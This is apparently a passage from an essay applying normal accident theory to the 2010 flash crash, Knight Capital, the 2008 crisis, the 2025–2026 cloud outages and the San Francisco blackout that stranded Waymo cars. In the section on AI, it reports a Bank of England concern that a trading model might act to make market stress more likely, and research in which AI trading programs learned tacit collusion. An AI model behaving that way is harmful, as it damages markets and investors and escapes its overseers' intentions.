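The report begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if the market falls. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with markets already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The report did not name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. Waddell & Reed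 said it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Volume is normally a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, but it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less and rarely hold much for long, were doing this. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

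A simple model shows why this matters. Let *B* be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons, and suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute. If total volume *V* settles down, then

*V* = *B* + 0.09*mV*, so *V* = *B* / (1 − 0.09*m*).

If nobody resells the contracts (*m* = 1), the program sells about 10% of *B* each minute. At *m* = 5 it sells 16%, and at *m* = 10 it sells 90%. Above about 11, volume and sales would keep increasing each other. The values of *m* are invented and the real market never settled down, but the program did use a measure of demand that its own sales could inflate.

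It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to the share market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, or shares in a fund that tracks the index. At 2:45:28, when unfilled buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level, the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

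Many individual shares kept falling. Trading programs at firms that normally stood ready to buy were set to pause when prices moved abnormally, and many paused at once. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, then reached a market with few real buyers. Some were filled at placeholder quotes, extreme prices that dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, some at a cent or less and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening but let smaller losses stand, including sales 55% below the 2:40 price.

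### What later research changed

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the emphasis on one order. It pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million and less than 9% of the volume while the order was being filled. These figures are fair, but under the model, the order should be compared with the number of contracts that traders were willing to hold rather than with volume.

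In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues measured this with confidential exchange records that identified the account on each side of every trade. They had all worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis, so this is not a fully independent check. They picked out 15 high-frequency traders, who did about a third of all trading on the three days before the crash, and 189 slower market makers, who did about a tenth. Together these firms never held more than 6,000 contracts on those three days or the day of the crash. While prices were falling, longer-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Arbitrageurs absorbed most of the difference, which moved the selling pressure into shares.

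Kirilenko and colleagues then asked whether the fast traders had behaved differently during the crash. They estimated an equation of this form for every second of trading:

Δ*y*ₜ = *α* + *φ*Δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + *δy*ₜ₋₁ + Σ *β*ᵢΔ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ

Here *y* is the group's holdings, *p* is the price, and the sum covers the current second and the 20 before it. The coefficients *β* describe how the group responds to price changes. For the high-frequency traders, only one coefficient differed significantly while prices were falling. A joint test found no significant change in their response, although the slower market makers' response did change.

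Fast traders seem to have behaved on 6 May roughly as they did on any other day, keeping small holdings and trading just ahead of price changes, rather than panicking or running wild as the usual story has it. On ordinary days they made 34% of the purchases that took up another trader's waiting offer, but 58% of those made just before the price rose. On 6 May they bought at first, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, as prices fell further. The test found no change in their behaviour, but it could have missed one because the fall lasted less than 14 minutes. The result still fits the point Dulac and colleagues made about engineering, that parts that each work properly can interact in an unsafe way.

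Other research has focused on the fact that the same US share trades on many exchanges. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line across these exchanges, so a seller on one can in effect reach buyers on all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that this arbitrage broke down, leaving sellers dependent on the few buyers on their own exchange. Their summary in INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first drifted apart across exchanges were also the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive, and this caution is justified because general alarm could have caused both the drift and the crash.

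In 2015 the American government charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But the government also accused him of spoofing on many days when no crash followed, so his orders alone do little to explain the crash.

### Which links were complex and which were tight

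The crash involved several links between parts, and they differ in both of Perrow's properties.

| Link | Interactive complexity | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Sell program and trading volume | High: the program's own sales raised the figure that set its speed | High: each minute's volume set the next sales |
| Futures and shares | Low: arbitrage between them is routine | High: programs traded both within seconds |
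| Falling shares and absent buyers | High: each firm had its own rules for pausing, which others could not see | High: many paused at about the same time |
| Stop-loss orders and placeholder quotes | High: nobody meant to trade at those quotes | High: the orders executed automatically |

Volume was indirect information, like the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island.

Someone following Hopkins could argue that this was a component failure accident. The seller chose a crude program although it had sold as many contracts safely before, and a better choice would probably have prevented the crash. The exchange had also foreseen that falling prices could trigger stop-loss orders and push prices down further, and had built a trading halt to prevent this. The argument works fairly well for the futures market but less well for shares, where firms' separate safety pauses removed the buyers and small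 investors' orders were filled at placeholder quotes never meant to be traded on. Each part worked as its owner had designed it to, and no exchange had a safeguard against the combination. The second half of the crash is therefore the better example of a system accident.

The evidence on fragmentation also complicates Perrow's advice to loosen links. The link between exchanges spread the selling, but it also gave sellers access to more buyers. When that link failed, each exchange became more isolated and prices fell further. Whether a link is dangerous depends on whether it spreads a disturbance more than it helps the system absorb it.

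### Trading halts and price bands as decoupling

The five-second halt was a form of decoupling. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the software checked whether a chain of stop orders would push the E-mini more than six index points, roughly half a percent, from a reference price. If so, it stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each day, and normal trading resumed.

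The halt added only five seconds of slack, far too little for a supervisor to work out what was happening. It probably helped by breaking the loop in which each sale lowered the price and set off another sale, and by letting buyers' orders build up before anyone could trade against them. The timing of the recovery suggests that the halt caused it, but one case cannot prove this. CME's markets used the mechanism regularly, with at least 77 such halts in 2010, eight of them in contracts on shares.

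Shares had no equivalent, because the rules for stopping the whole market required a larger fall than the one that occurred and did not apply when an individual share fell to a cent. Regulators first introduced pauses for individual shares, banned placeholder quotes, and then replaced the pauses with price bands, which took effect from 2013 under the name "limit up-limit down". For most of the day, shares in most large companies can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. These limits would now interrupt a fall like the 60% losses of 2010 long before it reached that size.

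The bands have the kind of side effects Perrow expected from safety devices. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 trading halts on fewer than 500 shares and funds. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, whose prices depend on arbitrageurs comparing each fund with the shares it holds. That comparison fails when the shares have stopped trading or their prices are unreliable, so halts in some securities made the prices of others harder to judge.

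China had a worse experience with trading halts in January 2016. Its new rule paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Investors who feared being trapped had a reason to sell before the limit, and the market closed early on two of the first four days. The regulator then suspended the rule. American market-wide halts, which start at 7% and last 15 minutes at that level, took effect on four days in March 2020 without a similar collapse. The effect of a halt therefore depends heavily on its design, including how much time it gives traders and what they expect when it ends.

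### Knight Capital: an equally fast component failure

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The firm accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped it once a customer had received all the shares ordered. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to open on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting,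 that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the installation.

When the market opened, the eighth server read the flag, started Power Peg and kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

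The Knight failure was a component failure accident in a tightly coupled but mostly linear system, closer to Perrow's dam than to his nuclear plant. There is some case for calling it a system accident, because the attempted repair resembles the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island and the errors of 2003, 2005 and 2012 had to combine. But the parts were linked in one direction and inside one firm: an order came in, a server ran the wrong code, and the code sent too many orders out. Anyone who asked what would happen if a server missed the update could have traced that sequence. The SEC found that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the event. It also noted that Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have shown millions going out for a few hundred coming in.

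Knight had more slack than its losses suggest. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm had also installed the new code in stages over several days, which normally limits damage because a fault shows up on a few machines first. The stages apparently revealed nothing in this case because the programme that used the flag had not yet opened.

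The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The main monitoring screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Since 2011 a federal rule had required brokers to have automatic controls on their access to markets, and Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under this rule. An automatic stop tied to the firm's total exposure would have reduced the loss even if nobody understood the fault, though this does not show that such limits can bound losses in general.

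### The dispute over 2008

Unlike these two events, the financial crisis of 2008 did lasting damage to the economy, and scholars disagree about whether it was a normal accident. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, argue that it was. They treat the unusually high number of mortgage defaults as a component failure. Because the financial sector was highly complex and tightly coupled, they argue, the defaults set off interactions that bankers and officials were poorly equipped to control. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* supports this view. It points out that risky mortgages were a small part of the American mortgage market, which was itself a small part of world credit, so their losses alone can hardly explain why banks failed on two continents. *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, in the same volume as Palmer and Maher's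 chapter, also uses the term "normal accident", but stresses that political and regulatory decisions had created the conditions for the crisis.

Perrow rejected this use of his theory. In his chapter of that volume, *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he agreed that the system was complex and tightly coupled but denied that this caused the crisis. He blamed leading financiers who knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and the public to great risks, and who had changed the rules for their own benefit. He wrote that complexity and coupling "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive." The abstract of his talk that April, *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks*, is milder, calling explanations based on systems "valuable but incomplete".

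Perrow disagrees with Palmer and Maher about what people must have foreseen for an event not to count as a system accident. A banker could know that mortgage securities were dangerous without knowing which firms would fail, or how one failure would make lenders refuse credit to others. Perrow is right about 2008 if general knowledge of the danger is enough, but Palmer and Maher have the better case if people must foresee the particular interaction.

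Perrow treated warnings inconsistently. He dismissed those before Three Mile Island but cited the many before 2008 as evidence that the financial crisis was not an accident. He could answer that the manager who neglected the memo gained nothing by neglecting it, while the financiers profited from the risks they ignored. That is a reason to judge the financiers more harshly, but it does not show that they foresaw how the crisis would unfold.

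Whether the crisis is called a normal accident matters less than the dispute suggests, because looser coupling would limit the size of a crisis on either view. Palmer and Maher, who also consider wrongdoing, want to restructure finance to make it simpler and more loosely coupled, though they expect powerful interests to resist. Perrow's argument implies that people should be held to account, but he accepts that complexity and coupling increased the damage.

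### What AI changes

The selling program in the 2010 crash followed a rule simple enough to state in one sentence, and investigators could read it afterwards. AI could make different firms act alike, speed up decisions that people used to make, and produce responses that follow no written rule.

The danger of many funds acting alike depends on how many contracts other traders are willing to hold. If twenty funds each sell 1,500 E-minis at different times of day, each sale is well below 6,000 contracts, the most that fast traders and market makers held in May 2010. If all twenty rely on the same model, and it responds to the same news by recommending that they sell at the same moment, 30,000 contracts reach the market together. That is close to the imbalance of the flash crash, though no single order is large enough to attract attention. The effect is the same whether the recommendation is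 sound or results from a fault shared by all copies of the model.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that AI-based strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks by acting alike under stress. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In the Bank's 2024 survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, three companies accounted for 44% of the outside model suppliers that British financial firms named, but only 2% of the firms' uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously. These shares may have changed considerably since.

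AI's speed matters most in the parts of finance that are still slow. Programs already place orders in a tiny fraction of a second, so AI can add little there. But in 2008, bankers took days or weeks to decide whether to keep lending to a troubled firm, which gave governments weekends to arrange rescues. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, argue that AI will help stabilize markets in some conditions, but that its speed is likely to make future crises more intense. A bank that expects others to withdraw wants to withdraw first, and AI lets all of them reach that decision sooner. Danielsson and Uthemann have also proposed that authorities use their own AI and set up lending that starts automatically in a crisis. This might be the only way to act in time, but it would add another fast component for the banks' models to predict, and so might increase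 interactive complexity.

Two sets of experiments suggest how AI traders might behave. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee had language models repeat an experiment previously run with financial professionals. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each first receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and a market maker adjusts the price after every trade. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase. If the next trader's hint is negative, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 to that trader, who should sell at 70 rather than copy the first buyer. The models followed their own hints more consistently than people had, which suggests that AI might reduce herding. But in other versions of the experiment, where following the crowd could be profitable, the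 models did follow it when explicitly told to maximize profit.

The result is less reassuring than it looks because the experiment gave traders separate hints. Firms that feed the same public news to the same model have nearly the same hint, so they could all sell at once without copying anyone.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) trained trading programs by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs learned to compete less with one another and earned more than they would have under full competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. In some conditions this happened because they punished aggressive trading, and in others because they all shared the same learning bias. A regulator who tested one program alone would have missed this behavior because it appeared only when several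 traded together. The simulation is far simpler than a real market, and it produced unfair profits and less accurate prices rather than a crash.

As of October 2026, no market crash has been shown to be caused by AI traders. Falls in share prices after news about AI companies don't count, since people can sell on such news without using AI. The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, because authorities may not know where to look. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) that most of these regulators were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked data and common definitions.

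The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 advised authorities and exchanges to consider whether AI trading calls for new or revised trading halts. A large advantage of halts is that they respond to prices, so an exchange does not need to understand or predict the models that move prices. Their weakness, which appeared in China in 2016, is that investors can learn to sell before the limit is reached. Investors there learned to do this within days, and a model trained on records of past halts could have learned it before the first halt.

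## Cloud outages in 2025 and 2026

A stock exchange can halt trading while prices settle, but a company that carries other firms' internet traffic cannot halt without causing the harm it wants to avoid. Three such companies had very large failures: Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, Cloudflare in November 2025 and Microsoft in November 2026. All three published detailed accounts, although each was describing its own mistakes. The Cloudflare outage is the most relevant to AI because it began with a data file for a machine-learning model.

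### How a database change stopped Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, passing on requests and filtering out attacks. Its Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to score each request for signs that it came from a bot (a program rather than a person). Customers use the scores to decide which bots to block. The model relies on about 60 traits of a request, called features, which are listed in a "feature file". Because attackers change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare's software builds a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on the network.

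Cloudflare (2025) published its account on 18 November, the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database to help stop one user's bad query from affecting others. The change also let users see the details of a second set of tables. The program that built the feature file requested a list of columns without specifying the database, so it now received duplicates.

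The software that handled traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded this limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the published figures do not fully explain how it passed 200. On machines with the newer version, the file caused an unhandled error that crashed the program. Visitors saw error pages on thousands of websites, including the social network X, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025). The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many people.

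Other Cloudflare services depended on the same software. Workers KV, which stores data for other programs, returned errors. Access, which checks the identity of customers' staff, rejected most new logins. Turnstile, a test that separates people from bots, did not load, so most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel. The company's debugging tools added information to every error and used so much processing power that they slowed the network further.

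An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, but staff initially suspected an attack. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and only the updated part produced bad files, so every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one. It failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which ran entirely outside its network, then went down by coincidence, and some staff thought an attacker was targeting both. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they had to infer the state of the system from misleading signs.

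At 13:05, staff reduced the damage by switching Workers KV and Access to an older version of the traffic software. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had sent out a good one by 14:30. A backlog of logins then overloaded the control panel until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Only two of the main steps were faults in the ordinary sense:

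| Step | Fault or working as built? |
|---|---|
| New database permissions | Working as built |
| Query that did not name its database | Fault, harmless until the permissions changed |
| Limit of 200 features | Working as built |
| Crash when a file exceeded the limit | Fault |
| Worldwide distribution within minutes | Working as built |
| Debugging tools that slowed the network | Working as built, with a harmful side effect |

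The table omits the bot-detection model because nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests it was defective. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have prevented the outage, because the software around it crashed or supplied a meaningless score.

*Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes the cause as a "component-level failure". This is mostly right, because the failure moved in one direction. The permissions changed the list, the list enlarged the file, and the file crashed the software. Engineers could have found the crash by testing the software with an oversized file. A simple check on the file's size would have prevented the accident, even if nobody had foreseen that database permissions could affect bot detection. The case for calling it a system accident is that nobody did foresee this connection, and staff needed two hours to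 find it. Tight coupling explains why an ordinary programming error affected so much of the internet.

### Automated processes collide at AWS

AWS rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its largest region, in Northern Virginia, failed for more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025, disrupting thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

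AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces new plans for DynamoDB's directory entries, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the system can survive the loss of one.

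Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that check was soon out of date. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the second Enactor deleted that old plan during its clean-up, even though it was in use. This left DynamoDB's main entry for the region empty, and no Enactor could repair it.

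Redundancy helped to cause this failure, as Perrow would have expected, because a single Enactor working through one plan at a time could not have collided with another. But the error was a race condition, a well-known kind of bug in which the result depends on which process finishes first. Repeating the check at the moment of writing can prevent it, and a test that deliberately delayed one Enactor might have revealed it. The empty entry alone is therefore weak evidence for Perrow's theory.

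The recovery is better evidence. Engineers restored the directory at 2:25 a.m., but AWS did not end the incident until 2:20 p.m., so more than four-fifths of the outage came after they had repaired the original fault. EC2, which rents out virtual computers, keeps a "lease" on each physical server and renews it through a check that needs DynamoDB. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When it returned, EC2's management software tried to renew them all, but many attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue.

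In a simple model of this failure, the software can renew *r* leases a minute and each attempt expires after *T* minutes, so it can clear a backlog of at most about *rT* in time. With invented values of 1,000 leases a minute and a ten-minute limit, it can handle 10,000 servers. If 50,000 were waiting, the last would need 50 minutes, so most attempts would expire and create more work. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted some of the management machines, which cleared the queues.

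Because of the delay, new virtual machines started before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks therefore treated working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, then restored it when a later check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, which led other automation to remove more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removal.

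The outage also revealed connections that few people would have looked for. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. It was designed to bypass an account system that failed to respond, but the account system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Virginia. Of the three outages, this one fits Perrow's definition best, mainly because of what happened after the directory failed.

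### Microsoft's bug and three ordinary conditions

Microsoft's outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 and left many customers without email for almost 24 hours. It affected hundreds of British hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices, and some operations were cancelled, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), which also cites an estimate of about $7 billion in losses. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* mentions problems with features of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and with the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as the cause.

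IANS's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) quotes an early explanation from Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, who blamed a hidden bug, extra traffic, and the loss of nearly 14% of server capacity to an unrelated problem the day before. The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, lists peak North American traffic separately and attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance.

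The bug arrived in July with a fix for the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Under heavy load, tasks on a server blocked one another while waiting for a shared resource, until the server stopped responding. At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem made Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange used. The servers began to fail in large numbers about 15 hours later, when American offices were busiest.

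Let the normal peak load on each server be 1. If traffic grows by a share *a* while a share *f* of the servers is missing, the load on each remaining server is

(1 + *a*) / (1 − *f*).

Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on the rest to 1.16 times normal. If Teams added 15% to the traffic, a figure chosen for illustration, that alone would raise the load to 1.15 times normal. Together they would raise it to 1.34 times normal, so a bug that appeared only above 1.3 would have stayed hidden until both happened at a busy hour. As servers failed, Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to the remaining servers. If half the servers are gone, the rest face at least twice the normal load.

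Barriers between groups of servers should have contained this cascade, but they failed because of what Lamanna called a separate issue. When North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other regions and overloaded servers there. At the worst point, more than 80% of North American servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.

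Recovery was slow because the servers that came back received so many waiting requests that they failed again. Day reports in *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage* that reversing recent updates had no effect on the bug, which was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of use, restart it, install a repair, restart it again and return it to service. They ruled out a traffic spike only at 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*.

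Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* treats the outage as a rare combination of events, which would support Perrow's theory. Microsoft's final report weakens that interpretation by describing the three conditions, even in combination, as "within normal operating parameters". If the gateway was supposed to handle all three at once, a server that stopped responding under them was a defective part. Lamanna said the load tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the bug was worse on newer machines with more.

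The failed barriers are closer to Perrow's idea, because two faults with no obvious connection combined to make a regional failure global. But overload from rerouted traffic is a familiar danger that the barriers were meant to contain. The Microsoft outage seems to have been a component failure accident, with some features of a system accident, that tight coupling made much larger. In an internal memo described by IBTimes UK, Lamanna said the component had a history of roughly ten years' worth of "acceptable failures", which may have been warnings. Hopkins would probably want to know what Microsoft had learned from them.

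### Software development as an alternative explanation

If testing could have caught so many of these faults, the way companies write software may explain the outages better than a theory of complex systems. *Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes this case about military accidents. It argues that normal accident theory and research on high-reliability organizations both start too late, because they examine how armed forces operate a system after designers have made most of the important safety decisions. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

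The article blames the "waterfall" method, in which contractors write the requirements, then design, build and test the software in a fixed order. The soldiers or sailors who will use the software try it near the end, when changes are expensive. The method therefore tends to produce confusing controls, hide problems that users would have noticed, and leave known faults unrepaired.

In 1991, the Patriot missile defence system at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system failed because a timing error in its software had grown during long, continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* concludes that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, since people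 understood the cause and had a fix. It also argues that a better safety culture in the Army would not have helped, because the gap was between the Army and its contractor.

This explanation fits Dhahran well but the cloud outages only in part. Cloudflare, AWS and Microsoft write much of the software they run, release changes often and learn within minutes how those changes perform. They already have much of the rapid feedback that the article recommends, and the outages happened anyway. The point about mistaken assumptions does apply to both. The Patriot specialists assumed regular restarts, Cloudflare's programmers assumed that a query would return one set of columns, and Microsoft's testers concentrated on weaker machines.

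The development explanation also doesn't account for the size of an accident. It can explain why a bad assumption got into a program, but its effects depend on what the program is connected to and how quickly errors spread. Perrow's complaint about hindsight applies here too. After an outage, it is easy to name the test that would have caught the bug, but engineers have to choose beforehand among far more possible tests than they can run. This is a better excuse for AWS, where the bug required rare timing, than for Cloudflare, which hadn't tested an oversized file.

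### Staged release and other remedies

Staged release means sending a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. It is a form of decoupling because it puts time between an error on one machine and the same error everywhere. Cloudflare's automated test took about three minutes to detect the errors on 18 November. If Cloudflare had sent each feature file to 1% of its machines and waited five minutes, an automatic rule could probably have stopped the file while 99% of the network still worked, without anyone having to understand the fault first. The wait would also have delayed the response to new bots by five minutes. Cloudflare did not include staged release of these files among the remedies it listed that day.

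A staged release tests a change only under the conditions that occur during the stages, so Microsoft saw no problem when it installed the July change in stages over several weeks. If the dangerous combination of traffic and maintenance arises on one day in 150, the chance of meeting it during a 30-day release is 1 − (149/150)³⁰, or about 18%. Staged release can also add complexity, because old and new versions run side by side. Cloudflare's gradual database update, for example, produced the mixture of good and bad files that confused its staff.

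The companies announced several other changes, which differ in their effects on Perrow's two properties:

| Remedy | Coupling | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare: check its own files as strictly as users' input | Looser, if the old file stays in use when a new one fails | Adds a check |
| Cloudflare: more switches that turn off a feature worldwide | Looser, once staff know what to turn off | Adds controls that affect many machines at once |
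| AWS: limit the capacity that failed health checks can remove | Looser | Adds a simple rule |
| AWS: slow incoming work as queues grow | Looser | Adds a feedback loop |
| Microsoft: smaller failure zones and divided gateway capacity | Looser | Removes links between servers |
| Microsoft: refuse some requests during an overload | Looser | Adds a rule for choosing which to refuse |

AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. This immediately removed the dangerous interaction. But AWS depends on such automation to maintain hundreds of thousands of directory records, so it planned to turn the programs back on.

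Microsoft's smaller zones address the cause of the global spread most directly, but isolation has a drawback, as it did when the links between stock exchanges failed in 2010. A pool of 100 servers with 20 spare can absorb a local surge that needs three extra servers, but if it is split into ten pools with two spare servers each, the same surge will overload a pool that receives all of it. A company that divides its capacity therefore has to buy more of it or accept more small outages in return for fewer large ones.

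Another of Microsoft's goals could tighten coupling. After a separate incident in which an urgent repair took five to six days to reach all its servers, the company set a target of detecting a security problem and safely installing the fix worldwide within an hour. The target is reasonable because attackers can exploit the delay, but a bad fix could spread just as quickly, since an hour leaves little time for the rollout stages that might reveal a fault.

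Microsoft also plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data on the health of its systems. This could help, because during the outage its staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to keep a shared record of what they knew. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about software failures, predicts that agents allowed to make repairs themselves will handle many incidents successfully, but could make an especially difficult one worse before calling for help. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' attempts to repair it, possibly while the agents were still making changes. Microsoft can get some of the benefit from agents that only read data, which can mislead engineers but cannot restart a server or reroute traffic.

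## Robotaxis and data centres on the power grid

The cloud outages began inside the companies' own networks, but AI systems also depend on electricity. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left driverless taxis standing in the way of ambulances, fire crews and buses. In Virginia, data centres, which house the servers for AI and other computing, have themselves disturbed the grid by disconnecting from it suddenly.

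### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). Traffic lights failed across the area, and the city advised people to stay at home.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was running a large fleet of driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

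Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its passenger service. The city's side comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing made together with the police, fire and emergency departments. The two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already dark |
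| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
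| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

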